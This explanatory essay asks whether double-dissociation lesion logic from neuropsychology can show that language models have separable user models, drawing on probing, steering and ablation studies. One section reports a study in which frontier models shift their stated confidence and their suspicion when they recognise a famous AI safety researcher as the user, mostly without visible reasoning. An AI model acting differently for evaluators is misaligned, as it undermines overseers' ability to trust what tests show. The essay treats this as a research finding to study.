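# Double dissociation as a test for separable user models in neural networks

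## Double dissociations, ablation and user models

In a double dissociation, one injury impairs ability A but spares ability B, and another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists treat this pattern as evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. In the textbook case, from the nineteenth century, Paul Broca's patients understood speech but could hardly produce it, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but understood little. Post-mortems showed damage in different places. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955.

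The same reasoning applies to artificial neural networks. In ablation, or lesioning, researchers disable or overwrite part of a trained network to see what it can no longer do. Unlike neurologists, they can choose which part to disable, test every ability on the same network, then undo the damage and start again.

Chatbots' ability to adapt to their users is a candidate for a double dissociation test. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, form internal representations of their users. It is an open question whether these representations depend on dedicated components or on ones that also serve other abilities.

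### User models

A user model is the information a language model holds internally about the person it is talking to, such as age, expertise or intent, and uses in its replies. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, although the user never named a country. If the user asks about "the capital", the model answers Paris. Had the user mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model would have assumed Japan. Because the answers are consistent with each other and change with the cue, it is reasonable to suppose that they depend on a single inference about the user.

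A language model can wrongly infer that a tourist from Ohio is Parisian. Choi and colleagues therefore judge a proposed user model against the language model's later behaviour rather than the facts about the user. They add follow-up questions to a conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence, and record which nationality the answers presuppose. They also trained a second network to answer questions about the first one's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). On real conversations, its answers matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the gender presupposed by the replies 73% of the time. A lesion experiment should therefore measure user modelling using replies that depend on the attribute being modelled.

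### The parts a lesion can target

Current language models are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in a stack of layers. At each token the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

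$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m$ from its MLP block, a small feed-forward network. Later layers work from this sum, so whatever an early layer adds about the user remains available further up unless something overwrites it.

Attention heads make up the attention block. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text and copies a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. Without heads, a remark about the Eiffel Tower in the first message could not affect an answer three messages later.

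Neurons are the units inside the MLP block. Each computes one number per position, and that number scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the residual stream. A mid-sized model has several hundred thousand neurons.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest is ablated. Arora and colleagues found that roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, were almost enough to reproduce how it chooses between singular and plural verbs.

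### Reading, steering and removing

Researchers do three quite different things with a user attribute inside a model, and only one of them is a lesion.

In probing, the researcher records activations from many conversations and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, did this for gender, race and class, using 2,500 synthetic prompts in which users described themselves. In the three largest of their four models, the probes ranked a random positive case above a random negative one more than 98% of the time. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model might never use it in its replies.

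Steering changes the attribute. The researcher replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction in activation space that a probe has found for the attribute, and lets the model continue. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from moved from Nigeria towards France. Reversing the sign moved the guesses the other way.

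Ablation removes it. With $v$ scaled to length one, a common form is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which deletes whatever $h$ contained along $v$ and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Other forms set neurons or heads to zero or to their average value, and they differ in how much else they disturb. Steering shows that a direction can move replies. Ablation asks whether ordinary replies need it, and the answers can differ: a strong push along a direction may change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction in normal conversation.

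The best-known evidence that user models exist and matter combines the first two operations. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched several open-weight chatbots for representations of the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with labelled users are scarce, so they had language models play different kinds of users. Linear probes separated the groups well. Without further training, the gender probes also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, so they probably hadn't merely learned the quirks of role-played dialogue.

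Chen and colleagues then tested for causal effects by measuring how attributes in the conversation change the internal representation and, separately, how editing the representation changes the reply. Across 120 requests, editing the representation had the same effects as stating the information about the user in the prompt. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more expensive items.

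The researchers initially included non-binary as a gender category but dropped it, partly because the resulting classifiers mixed up gender identity with sexual orientation. A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not match its label. A more important limitation here is that the experiments intervene only by steering and examine only how replies are tailored to the user. They therefore support the claim that user representations influence replies, but they don't test whether the same directions also serve some other ability.

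Fewer studies have tested removal. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, before a request for five films. Larger differences in activations were associated with larger changes in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Projecting out the cue's direction often suppressed the change, but how selectively it did so varied with the model and the attribute.

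### Recognised users in frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models and broad attributes. In an August 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined a much more specific inference in frontier models, that the user is a particular well-known person. They call the capacity to make and use such inferences user awareness. Models have the opportunity to make them fairly often, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts the e-mail address of a logged-in user's account in the model's context.

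They ran 280 identities through the tool: 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented ordinary Americans. Every identity was paired with the same tasks, which had nothing to do with who was asking. In one task, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would really act that way. Claude Sonnet 5 reported confidence 1.4 percentage points lower on average with famous AI people than with ordinary users, and the drop was strongly concentrated in some of those people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points, and replies to her borderline requests showed suspicion 7.3 points less often.

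The effect also appears in models other than Claude. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 after correction for multiple tests. But the person who produces the largest shift varies by model. On the Chinese model GLM-5.2 it was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th.

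These shifts on fixed prompts are small, and Zhong and colleagues do not regard them as obviously harmful, but they are worrying because they are hard to see. In the main experiment, a judge model found explicit reasoning about the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, and Askell's effect on confidence stayed at about 5 points with reasoning switched off. Detecting or removing such an influence may require working on the activations, which makes it important to know what else those activations do.

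In the study, a plain statement that the user tests models for misalignment also lowered confidence, but without reasoning this effect shrank much more than the effect of a famous name did. This is a hint that information about a user may reach the reply by two routes, in which case a lesion to one could leave the other working.

### Separate machinery or general inference

One hypothesis is that user modelling has a separable mechanism, meaning that training has produced parts that the model needs for representing its user but not for some other skill. The rival hypothesis is that the model represents its user with the same parts it uses for other inferences. To predict text, a network has to infer many things from context, such as that a story takes place in winter or that its narrator is a doctor. The same heads and neurons could also infer that the user is French.

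Existing results offer weak evidence both for and against a separable user model. Every self-description that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used for training also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, and the probes still recovered the user's own attributes. So the activations distinguish the user from other people. That might reflect dedicated machinery, but it could also reflect the general ability to track which attribute belongs to whom, which any model needs to follow a novel. The 2026 paper *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes users' knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs as coherent low-dimensional subspaces, with no single generic "user" direction. If that is right, the candidate component (the heads, neurons, weights or directions proposed as carrying the user model) may have to be several components.

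The neuron-level evidence leans towards reuse. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B user messages, such as one from someone who lifts heavy weights, asked for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user, and traced which neurons contributed to the entry for gender. Many of the neurons had descriptions that fit gender in general, such as references to gender identity and pronouns. I would expect this anyway, though, because the infobox contains the word "gender", which would engage general gender neurons. The descriptions are also automatically generated and crude. In the same paper, a neuron that almost perfectly picked out sums ending in 1 had a description about the conjunction "and".

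To test the hypotheses with lesions, one needs a definition of separability that does not mention lesions. If "separable" simply meant "open to double dissociation", every double dissociation would prove separability by definition and the experiment would test nothing. The definition has to concern the intact network. Fix in advance what counts as a part: heads, say, or neurons, or directions. For an ability $X$, let $S_X$ be the set of parts that carry the information $X$ requires from the input to the reply in normal operation. User modelling $U$ then has a separable mechanism, relative to another skill $C$, if

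$$S_U \setminus S_C \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if it depends on some parts on which $C$ does not. Whether the kitchen and the bedroom are on different fuses is likewise a fact about the wiring of a house, true or false before anyone pulls a fuse.

Two skills can be separable in this sense and still share much of the network. Both will use the layer that turns tokens into vectors, for instance. Separability also depends on what counts as a part, because two skills can use the same neurons but different directions, which would make them separable as directions but not as neurons.

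### The ideal result

The experiment needs a comparison skill, an ability that should survive when the candidate component is ablated. Inferring the same attribute for someone else in the conversation, like the rich neighbour, would be a demanding choice, because it differs from user modelling in little except whom the inference is about. Suppose that both skills start at 80% accuracy, on tests where guessing would give 20%. The ideal outcome would look something like this:

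| Invented figures: accuracy after the lesion | User modelling | Comparison skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 40% | 76% |
| Lesion B | 75% | 45% |

Lesion A lowers performance on user modelling by 40 points and on the comparison skill by 4. On its own, this is a single dissociation, and it may only show that user modelling is more fragile and declines first under any damage. Lesion B makes that explanation less plausible, because it lowers user modelling by 5 points and the comparison skill by 35.

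Researchers have long disagreed about how much to infer from such a table. Some conclude that the two skills have separate mechanisms, because damage to a single shared mechanism should not be able to hurt each skill while sparing the other. Critics reject this inference because a network with no separate parts can produce the same four numbers. Others accept it only under stated conditions about how performance depends on the underlying mechanism and how the lesions affect that mechanism.

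## The case for inferring separate mechanisms

Teuber proposed the double dissociation to settle how to interpret a single deficit. Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and he wanted to know whether the region was specifically visual. As the philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber thought it would not be enough to show that the same patients could still tell things apart by touch. One region might serve both senses, and damage might impair vision more easily.

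Teuber drew on Karl Lashley's experiments with rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while a simpler maze habit survived the loss of up to 50%. A lesion of 30% would therefore produce a single dissociation between the two mazes because the complex maze was harder, even though neither depended on a particular part of the cortex.

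Greater fragility of vision can't explain the first patient's deficit if a second patient, injured elsewhere, has lost discrimination by touch but not by sight. If the two abilities had the same basis and vision was more fragile, an injury severe enough to impair touch should have impaired vision as well. The second patient's intact vision also suggests that vision doesn't need the area of the second injury, just as the first patient's intact touch suggests that touch doesn't need the temporal lobes. In the notation used above for user modelling $U$ and a comparison skill $C$, the pair of cases supports both $S_U \setminus S_C \neq \varnothing$ and $S_C \setminus S_U \neq \varnothing$.

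A double dissociation between two patients led psychologists to revise their models of memory. In the 1960s, the dominant models held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted these models. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order, so he had apparently lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who had a head injury. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet his long-term learning was normal. When Warrington first told Shallice about the case, he replied that it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favour models with a second route into long-term memory.

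KF's case mattered so much because the old theory was consistent with HM's deficit but not with KF's. A theory of user modelling can also be consistent with only one of two opposite deficits. Suppose that a language model first infers the attributes of everyone in a conversation and then selects the user's. A lesion to the second step could impair user modelling alone, but no lesion should impair the general inference while leaving user modelling intact. Finding a lesion that did so would be strong evidence against the theory.

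### Two routes from print to speech

Reading aloud is the most fully worked example. A skilled reader of English can pronounce *yacht*, which breaks the spelling rules, and *biddle*, which is not a word. Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, explains these abilities with two procedures. One looks up a known word's pronunciation in a mental lexicon, and the other converts letters to sounds by rule. The rules alone would make *yacht* rhyme with "matched", and the lexicon has no entry for *biddle*, so each procedure can do something the other cannot. Either procedure works for a regular word like *maid*.

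The model therefore makes different predictions for damage to each route. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), gives the scores of two patients who match them closely:

| | Regular words | Irregular words | Non-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: lexical route damaged | intact | impaired | intact |
| Patient KT | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Prediction: rule route damaged | intact | intact | impaired |
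| Patient WB | about 90% of all real words | (included at left) | almost none |

A difference in task difficulty could explain either patient's loss alone, but not both. If irregular words are harder than non-words, KT may have lost only the harder task, but WB should then have lost irregular words before non-words. If non-words are harder because nobody has practised them, that would explain WB's loss but not KT's.

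KT's mistakes also fit the model. About 85% of the errors on irregular words were pronunciations that the spelling rules would give, as would be expected if an intact rule route were working without the lexicon. Bullinaria found that a damaged network with only one route makes the same kind of error, which weakens this evidence. However, his single-route networks did not reproduce WB's pattern, so KT and WB together are again stronger evidence than KT alone.

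Evidence also comes from healthy readers, who read irregular words more slowly than regular ones. Coltheart reports that the delay is smaller the later the irregularity falls in the word. It is large for *chef*, smaller for *sown* and absent for *steak*. A rule route that works from left to right would explain this, because the lexicon has more time to supply the pronunciation before the rules reach a late irregularity. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, grants that inferences from single patients are open to several artefacts, including differences in task demands, differences between people before their injuries, and reorganisation afterwards. His main reason for thinking that these artefacts are not critical is that findings from well-studied patients agree with those from normal subjects.

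Even so, the scores of KT and WB are compatible with diagrams other than Coltheart's. Bullinaria points out that some researchers have explained the same dissociation with modules arranged in series instead of in parallel. The evidence that some separable parts exist is stronger than the evidence for any particular arrangement of them.

### What the inference assumes

Deficits reveal the structure of an intact system only under certain assumptions. *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017) takes four of these from a 1986 paper by the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza: fractionation, modularity, transparency and universality. It concludes that all four are still defensible for patients. The case for them is very different in an artificial network.

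Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same cognitive architecture. Neuropsychologists need it because they never see the same brain damaged in two ways. KT and WB were different people, so their scores are evidence about a single reading system only if both had the same system before the damage. Researchers also can't easily find two patients with the same damage. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), calculate that a system with $n$ components and $m$ pathways, each of which can be damaged or spared, has $2^{m+n}$ possible patterns of damage. With ten of each, that is about a million.

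Both lesions in a network start from the same model, so the problem of universality doesn't arise. Universality matters only when generalising from one language model to others. It looks doubtful there, because Zhong and colleagues found that the famous user with the largest effect differed between models.

Transparency, which Coltheart calls subtractivity, means that damage removes or weakens parts but adds no new ones. What remains works as before, as far as it can without the missing parts. This is hard to check in patients, because months may pass between injury and testing. Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling*, discuss people who can't name an object they see but can mime its use. They may have an intact route from sight to action, or they may be working out the use from the object's shape, which healthy people don't normally need to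 do. A network with frozen weights grows no new connections after a lesion, but it could still work around the damage. For example, a language model that reasons in text before replying might reread the conversation and infer again who the user is.

A damaged component can also interfere with intact ones. Humphreys and colleagues built a network that chose actions for objects by two routes, one directly from the object's appearance and one through knowledge of what the object was. When they damaged the direct route, it sent noise to the output units and disrupted the choice, although the other route was intact. The network still chose correctly when given only the object's name, which didn't engage the damaged route. An experimenter who inferred the location of the damage from the deficit alone would have picked the wrong route or both. The same problem can arise in transformers, because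 every later layer works from a residual stream that the lesion has altered.

Modularity is the assumption that transfers worst from neuropsychology to language models. Neuropsychologists commonly assume that the mind has somewhat independent components, though they disagree about how independent. A double dissociation then helps to decide which tasks use which components. Researchers dispute whether user modelling in a language model has its own components, so an experimenter can't assume that it does and must take seriously explanations without modules.

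Fractionation is the requirement that damage can affect one component and spare another. Coltheart noted in 2001 that the mind might have functionally separate modules that are intermingled in the brain. Almost any injury would then affect many of them, and patients would show no clean dissociations. Failing to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Ablation can target a single neuron or direction, which makes it a better test than a stroke, but only if the experimenter has identified the right ones. If user modelling and the comparison skill use different directions in the activations of the same neurons, removing those neurons will impair both.

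Finally, even a precisely controlled lesion is informative only if the tasks are well chosen. Irregular words and non-words work well because reading them requires different routes. If researchers had tested KT and WB only on regular words, both would have scored well and the damage would have gone unnoticed. A test of user modelling can fail in the same way. If the user has written "I am French" and the question is about the user's nationality, the model may copy the word from the text, so an intact score would be weak evidence that its user model is undamaged. Questions that depend on an unstated inference, like the exchange rate in the example from Choi and colleagues, leave less room for copying. Experimenters can at least run thousands of items and match the two tasks for difficulty on the undamaged model, which is impossible with a patient whose scores before the injury are unknown.

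### Evidence, not proof

Teuber overstated the case when he called double dissociation what one needs for "conclusive proof" of specificity. In 1968 the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz said the pattern was not logically sufficient to establish this, though he later described the inference as a pragmatic argument that was no less valuable for that. In his 1988 book, Shallice complained that people had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems as almost a matter of logic.

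Critics nevertheless often attack the stronger claim that every double dissociation implies separate modules. By 2000, Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett had published a paper titled "Why double dissociations don't mean much". They and others had counterexamples, such as David Plaut's network, in which different lesions produced opposite deficits although neither task had its own part of the network. If the method relied on the stronger claim, one such network would refute it.

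Davies accepts the counter-examples but denies that the method needs the rule. On his account, researchers use inference to the best explanation, in which they ask which available theory makes the finding most probable and explains it best, given everything else they know. Psychologists learn from reaction times even though those don't logically imply a theory of the mind either. The networks have changed the comparison by adding serious alternatives. Separate modules were the best explanation almost by default when the only alternative was a diagram that didn't explain how opposite deficits could arise.

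This also brings Davies closer to some of the critics. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater rejects double dissociation as an abstract principle for finding cognitive structure, but wants researchers to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence, which Davies could accept. Clark Glymour, in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), asks which methods could reliably identify the architecture of the mind from patients' deficits. Davies answers that the data need only change the relative support for the theories under consideration, not identify the right theory among all possible ones.

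Bayes' theorem makes the shift precise. Let $T_2$ be the theory that two tasks have separate mechanisms, $T_1$ the theory that they share one, and $D$ the double dissociation. Then

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

The last ratio is how the theories stood before the finding. The one before it, the likelihood ratio, measures what the finding adds.

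Davies works through an invented brain with two locations. If a single mechanism spread over both does both tasks, he supposes that two patients show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two mechanisms, they may also be spread out, and the probability is again 0.001. Or each may have its own location. The probability is then 0.1 for patients with injuries in different places and zero for patients with injuries in the same place. With the two layouts equally likely, and the two injury patterns too, the average for $T_2$ is

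$$\frac{0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1 + 0}{4} = 0.0255,$$

so the likelihood ratio is 25.5. If scans show that the injuries are in different places, only the cases with 0.001 and 0.1 remain, and the ratio rises to 50.5. Someone who had thought a single mechanism 100 times as likely would still favour it after this, but only by about two to one.

The extra evidence from location depends on the mechanisms being in the same places in both patients. If they were as likely to have swapped places as not, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. With copies of one network, the experimenter knows where each lesion is and the mechanisms can't have moved, so Teuber's original requirement of different lesion sites is easy to meet.

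Davies made up these probabilities, but experimenters can estimate such figures by damaging networks. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) trained a single-route network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. Their strictest standard for a dissociation required a copy to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and at most 50% on the other. On this standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs but lost irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. Pairing that copy with each of the 126 gives 126 double dissociations among about 94 million possible pairs, or about 1.3 in a million, which Davies takes as his estimate of $P(D \mid T_1)$. He suggests estimating $P(D \mid T_2)$ by applying the same kind of damage to a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs.

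The figure of 1.3 in a million holds only for a pair of lesions picked at random, so a double dissociation found by searching can be weaker evidence against a shared mechanism. Plunkett and Bandelow found one in a single-route network by making thousands of lesions and looking through the results. Ablation researchers also search, often through many heads, neurons or directions, before they report the most selective ones. If they choose both lesions on the same test items that they use to demonstrate the dissociation, the relevant probability is that of finding at least one such pair anywhere in the search, which can be far higher.

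## Selective deficits in networks without separate parts

Two patients, PW and CAV, had opposite reading difficulties. PW could read 67% of words for concrete things but only 13% of abstract words, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. If KT and WB are evidence for two reading routes, then by the same reasoning PW and CAV would be evidence that the brain also has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

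Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built a network without separate systems and produced a double dissociation by damaging it in two places. Plaut analysed the result further in "Double dissociation without modularity" (1995), which critics of the method still cite.

### One network, two kinds of word

The network turns spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for meaning and 61 for sounds. Each meaning unit stands for a feature, such as being alive, being found in woods or having to do with money. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, in pairs that differ by a single letter, such as *tart* and *tact* or *rope* and *role*.

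Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7. Abstract words were given fewer because their meaning depends more on context. The *phase* of the moon and a *phase* of development have little in common, so the word on its own brings few features reliably to mind.

Letters activate meanings in two steps. A direct pathway first produces a rough version of the meaning. A loop from the meaning units to ten "clean-up" units and back then pulls this version, over several cycles, towards the nearest meaning the network has learned. Every word uses both the direct pathway and the loop.

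Plaut and Shallice removed between 5% and 70% of one set of connections at a time, and repeated each lesion fifty times with different random connections. Two of these lesions give the double dissociation that Plaut discussed in 1995:

| Words read correctly | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from letters into the direct pathway | 53% | 25% |
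| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of the connections into the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

General fragility can't explain the network's scores any more than the patients'.

The difference arises because concrete words have more features than abstract words. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which strongly drive the clean-up units. If damage to the direct pathway leaves the first version of the meaning poor, the loop can often repair it. The loop helps abstract words much less, so they depend more on the direct pathway. When damage removes most of the loop, concrete words lose their main support, but the direct pathway can still produce many abstract words by itself.

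Plaut and Shallice checked this account in the undamaged network. The clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed closer to 0.5 for abstract ones, as the account predicts. They also predicted that abstract words would be nearer their final meaning before the loop took effect, but concrete words were nearer.

The direction of the network's mistakes reversed along with its scores. After damage to the direct pathway, it misread an abstract word as its concrete partner (*tact* as "tart") about four times as often as the reverse. After damage to the loop, it misread concrete words as their abstract partners but never the reverse. So even opposite patterns of error can come from a shared mechanism.

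### Opposite deficits from the same pathway

The table shows the network's average scores, but the effects of individual lesions varied. *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023) reports that in Plaut's study, random damage to either pathway could cause either deficit. Two copies of the network could therefore show a double dissociation even if both were damaged in the same pathway.

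We should expect some reversals with so few words. Abstract words score 27 points lower on average after the 20% lesion to the direct pathway. If each word failed independently at the average rate for its type, abstract words would still score higher after about 2% of such lesions.

Malharin and Magnuson tested whether a much simpler network would behave the same way. Their network has one set of units for sounds and one for meanings, with connections from sound to meaning and among the meaning units. They trained ten versions from different random starting weights on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made damaged copies by randomly removing between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Lesions between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every severity, while lesions among the meaning units impaired only concrete words. The location of the damage therefore affected which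 deficits appeared, but opposite deficits could result from damage to the same set of connections.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained opposite deficits without even varying the severity of the damage. Their network has a single hidden layer of 200 units and forms English plurals and past tenses. They made 1,065 copies of the trained network, removed a random 3% of the connections from each, and compared each damaged copy's score with the original's.

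The scores formed skewed bell curves. Most lesions did moderate harm, while a few did very little and a few did severe harm. A lesion's effect on one kind of word only partly predicted its effect on another, so some lesions left regular verbs nearly intact and ruined irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett conclude that double dissociations can simply be the tails of such curves.

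The evidence is weaker for some pairs of categories than for others. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so losing one noun lowered the score by five percentage points, and wide variation is unsurprising. There were 122 irregular verbs, and few lesions spared them while badly damaging regular verbs. Plunkett and Bandelow later counted a similar imbalance, with 126 dissociations in one direction and one in the other.

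Juola and Plunkett worry mainly about which cases are published. A neurologist in an emergency ward sees many patients with an unremarkable mixture of problems and writes up the rare one with a selective deficit, so readers see only the extremes of the distribution of deficits.

Researchers who search a language model for selective ablations deliberately pick the most extreme results. Imagine 1,000 lesions of equal size that on average harm user modelling and a comparison skill equally. Suppose the difference between the two losses varies across lesions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most extreme lesion in each direction will typically show a difference of about 16 points. These two lesions would look like a double dissociation if they were reported without the other 998.

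Testing the chosen lesions on new questions solves only part of this problem. It exposes lesions that looked selective because of the questions in the first test. But a lesion may also have cut, by chance, connections that matter more for one skill. That dissociation will replicate on new questions, even though nothing in the network is organised around the two skills. To judge the dissociation, one needs to know how often random lesions of the same size produce one as strong.

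### Shared systems with unequal demands

The explanation of Plaut's result also applies outside reading. McClelland and Lupyan describe its general form in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. A single system processes two categories of items, but those in one category have some property that makes them depend more on a certain part of the system. In Plaut's case the property was the number of features. An experimenter who didn't know about the features would see only that the lesions affected concrete and abstract words differently.

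McClelland and Lupyan add an example in which the two impairments occur before learning. Their intact network learned to form all its regular and irregular past tenses correctly. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. In another version, they kept the connections but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, as if a child had failed to hear the "-ed". This network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

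The second impairment changes only the examples the network learns from, so it is not a lesion. Researchers avoid this complication when they ablate copies of one trained language model. It would return if they compared models trained on different data, for instance if one had been trained on few conversations in which users describe themselves.

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, uses everyday examples to argue for scepticism about such inferences. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. It would be wrong to infer a separate digestive system for each food, because the same system digests both and only some subtle chemistry differs.

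In another of his examples, an athlete with blisters from the javelin can still put the shot, and one with blisters from the shot can still throw the javelin. Both events use the same hand, but the javelin and the shot press on different parts of it.

In Chater's most troubling example, people normally write on a blackboard and pick fruit standing up, using their right hand. Someone who injures that hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures a leg can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair. The injuries produce a double dissociation even though both tasks normally use the same limbs, because the tasks differ only in how people can do them when a limb is injured.

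These examples weaken the case for inferring separability to different degrees. In the allergy example, the allergies do reveal separable parts under the definition $S_U \setminus S_C \neq \varnothing$, but the parts are very small, and it would be a mistake to conclude that most of the system is separate. In the blackboard example, no limb is used for only one task, so inferring separable parts from the double dissociation would be wrong even under this weak definition.

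A language model could also have a fallback for only one of two skills. If an ablation removes what the model has inferred about the user's nationality, the model might still guess it from British spellings in the user's latest message. It can't do this for a neighbour the user mentions, because the neighbour has written nothing in the conversation. An ablation that disrupted inferences about both people equally could therefore appear to spare user modelling.

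In 1994, the neuropsychologist Martha Farah questioned a different assumption, which she called the locality assumption. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, explain it as the idea that subsystems interact so little that damage to one leaves processing in the others undisturbed. Farah presented models whose parts interact fully but still show double dissociations when damaged, so a double dissociation is not evidence that the undamaged parts worked normally.

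Medler and colleagues noticed that Farah's models, and most others of the kind, had some specialisation of units built in. They wanted to see whether networks would learn to specialise, and whether lesions would correctly reveal that specialisation. One of their networks judged logical arguments using nine hidden units, which they removed one at a time. The network made 192 errors on "if … then" arguments without unit 5, and 192 errors on "not both" arguments without unit 6. In each case, it made no errors on any other kind of argument.

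When Medler and colleagues examined the intact network, they found that only unit 6 was specialised for one kind of argument, although lesioning the two units had produced a clean double dissociation. Unit 5 responded to both kinds, even though the network could judge "not both" arguments without it. The lesions had correctly shown that the units differed, but not what unit 5 responded to. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside the network, though not the specialisation that the errors suggest.

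### Transistors needed for one video game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a chip whose workings engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. In a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

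Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped one or two of the games. Some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and another necessary only for *Space Invaders* form a double dissociation, and one might be tempted to call them the *Donkey Kong* transistor and the *Space Invaders* transistor.

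Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the chip can no longer perform. A different set of games would divide the transistors differently. The chip does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit for arithmetic, but they don't correspond to games. Jonas and Kording think they might have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

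The lesions correctly showed that starting *Donkey Kong* depended on a transistor that the other games did not need, but it would be a mistake to name a part's function after the test that detected it.

The same mistake is easy to make with user modelling. Users often describe themselves at the start of a conversation, so an attention head that retrieves information from far back in the text might be necessary for answering a question about the user but not one about a neighbour mentioned a moment ago. An experimenter could mistake this head for part of a user model, but moving the remark about the neighbour to the start would make the head necessary for both questions.

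Jonas and Kording's chip experiment shows that lesion results can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often they are in neural networks such as language models. Removing a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas trained networks usually spread their work over many connections and lose performance gradually. Jonas and Kording also tested only whether the games would start, not whether they were playable.

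### What the counterexamples refute

Critics of double dissociation make three claims that need separate answers: that the inference is invalid, that double dissociations provide little information, and that nobody has defined a module clearly enough to look for one.

The networks establish the first claim, which defenders of the method accept. Davies notes that Van Orden, Pennington and Stone titled a 2001 paper "What do double dissociations prove?" and that nobody seems to publish papers titled "What does data prove?"

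The claim that double dissociations tell us little is harder to establish, because it requires a likelihood ratio close to 1. In an early paper, Chater argued that double dissociations can occur in a fully distributed system, but he and Bullinaria later found that the dissociations disappeared as such networks were made larger. Chater also thinks that even a single dissociation can count heavily against a theory if a whole class of models can't reproduce it, citing WB's deficit as an example.

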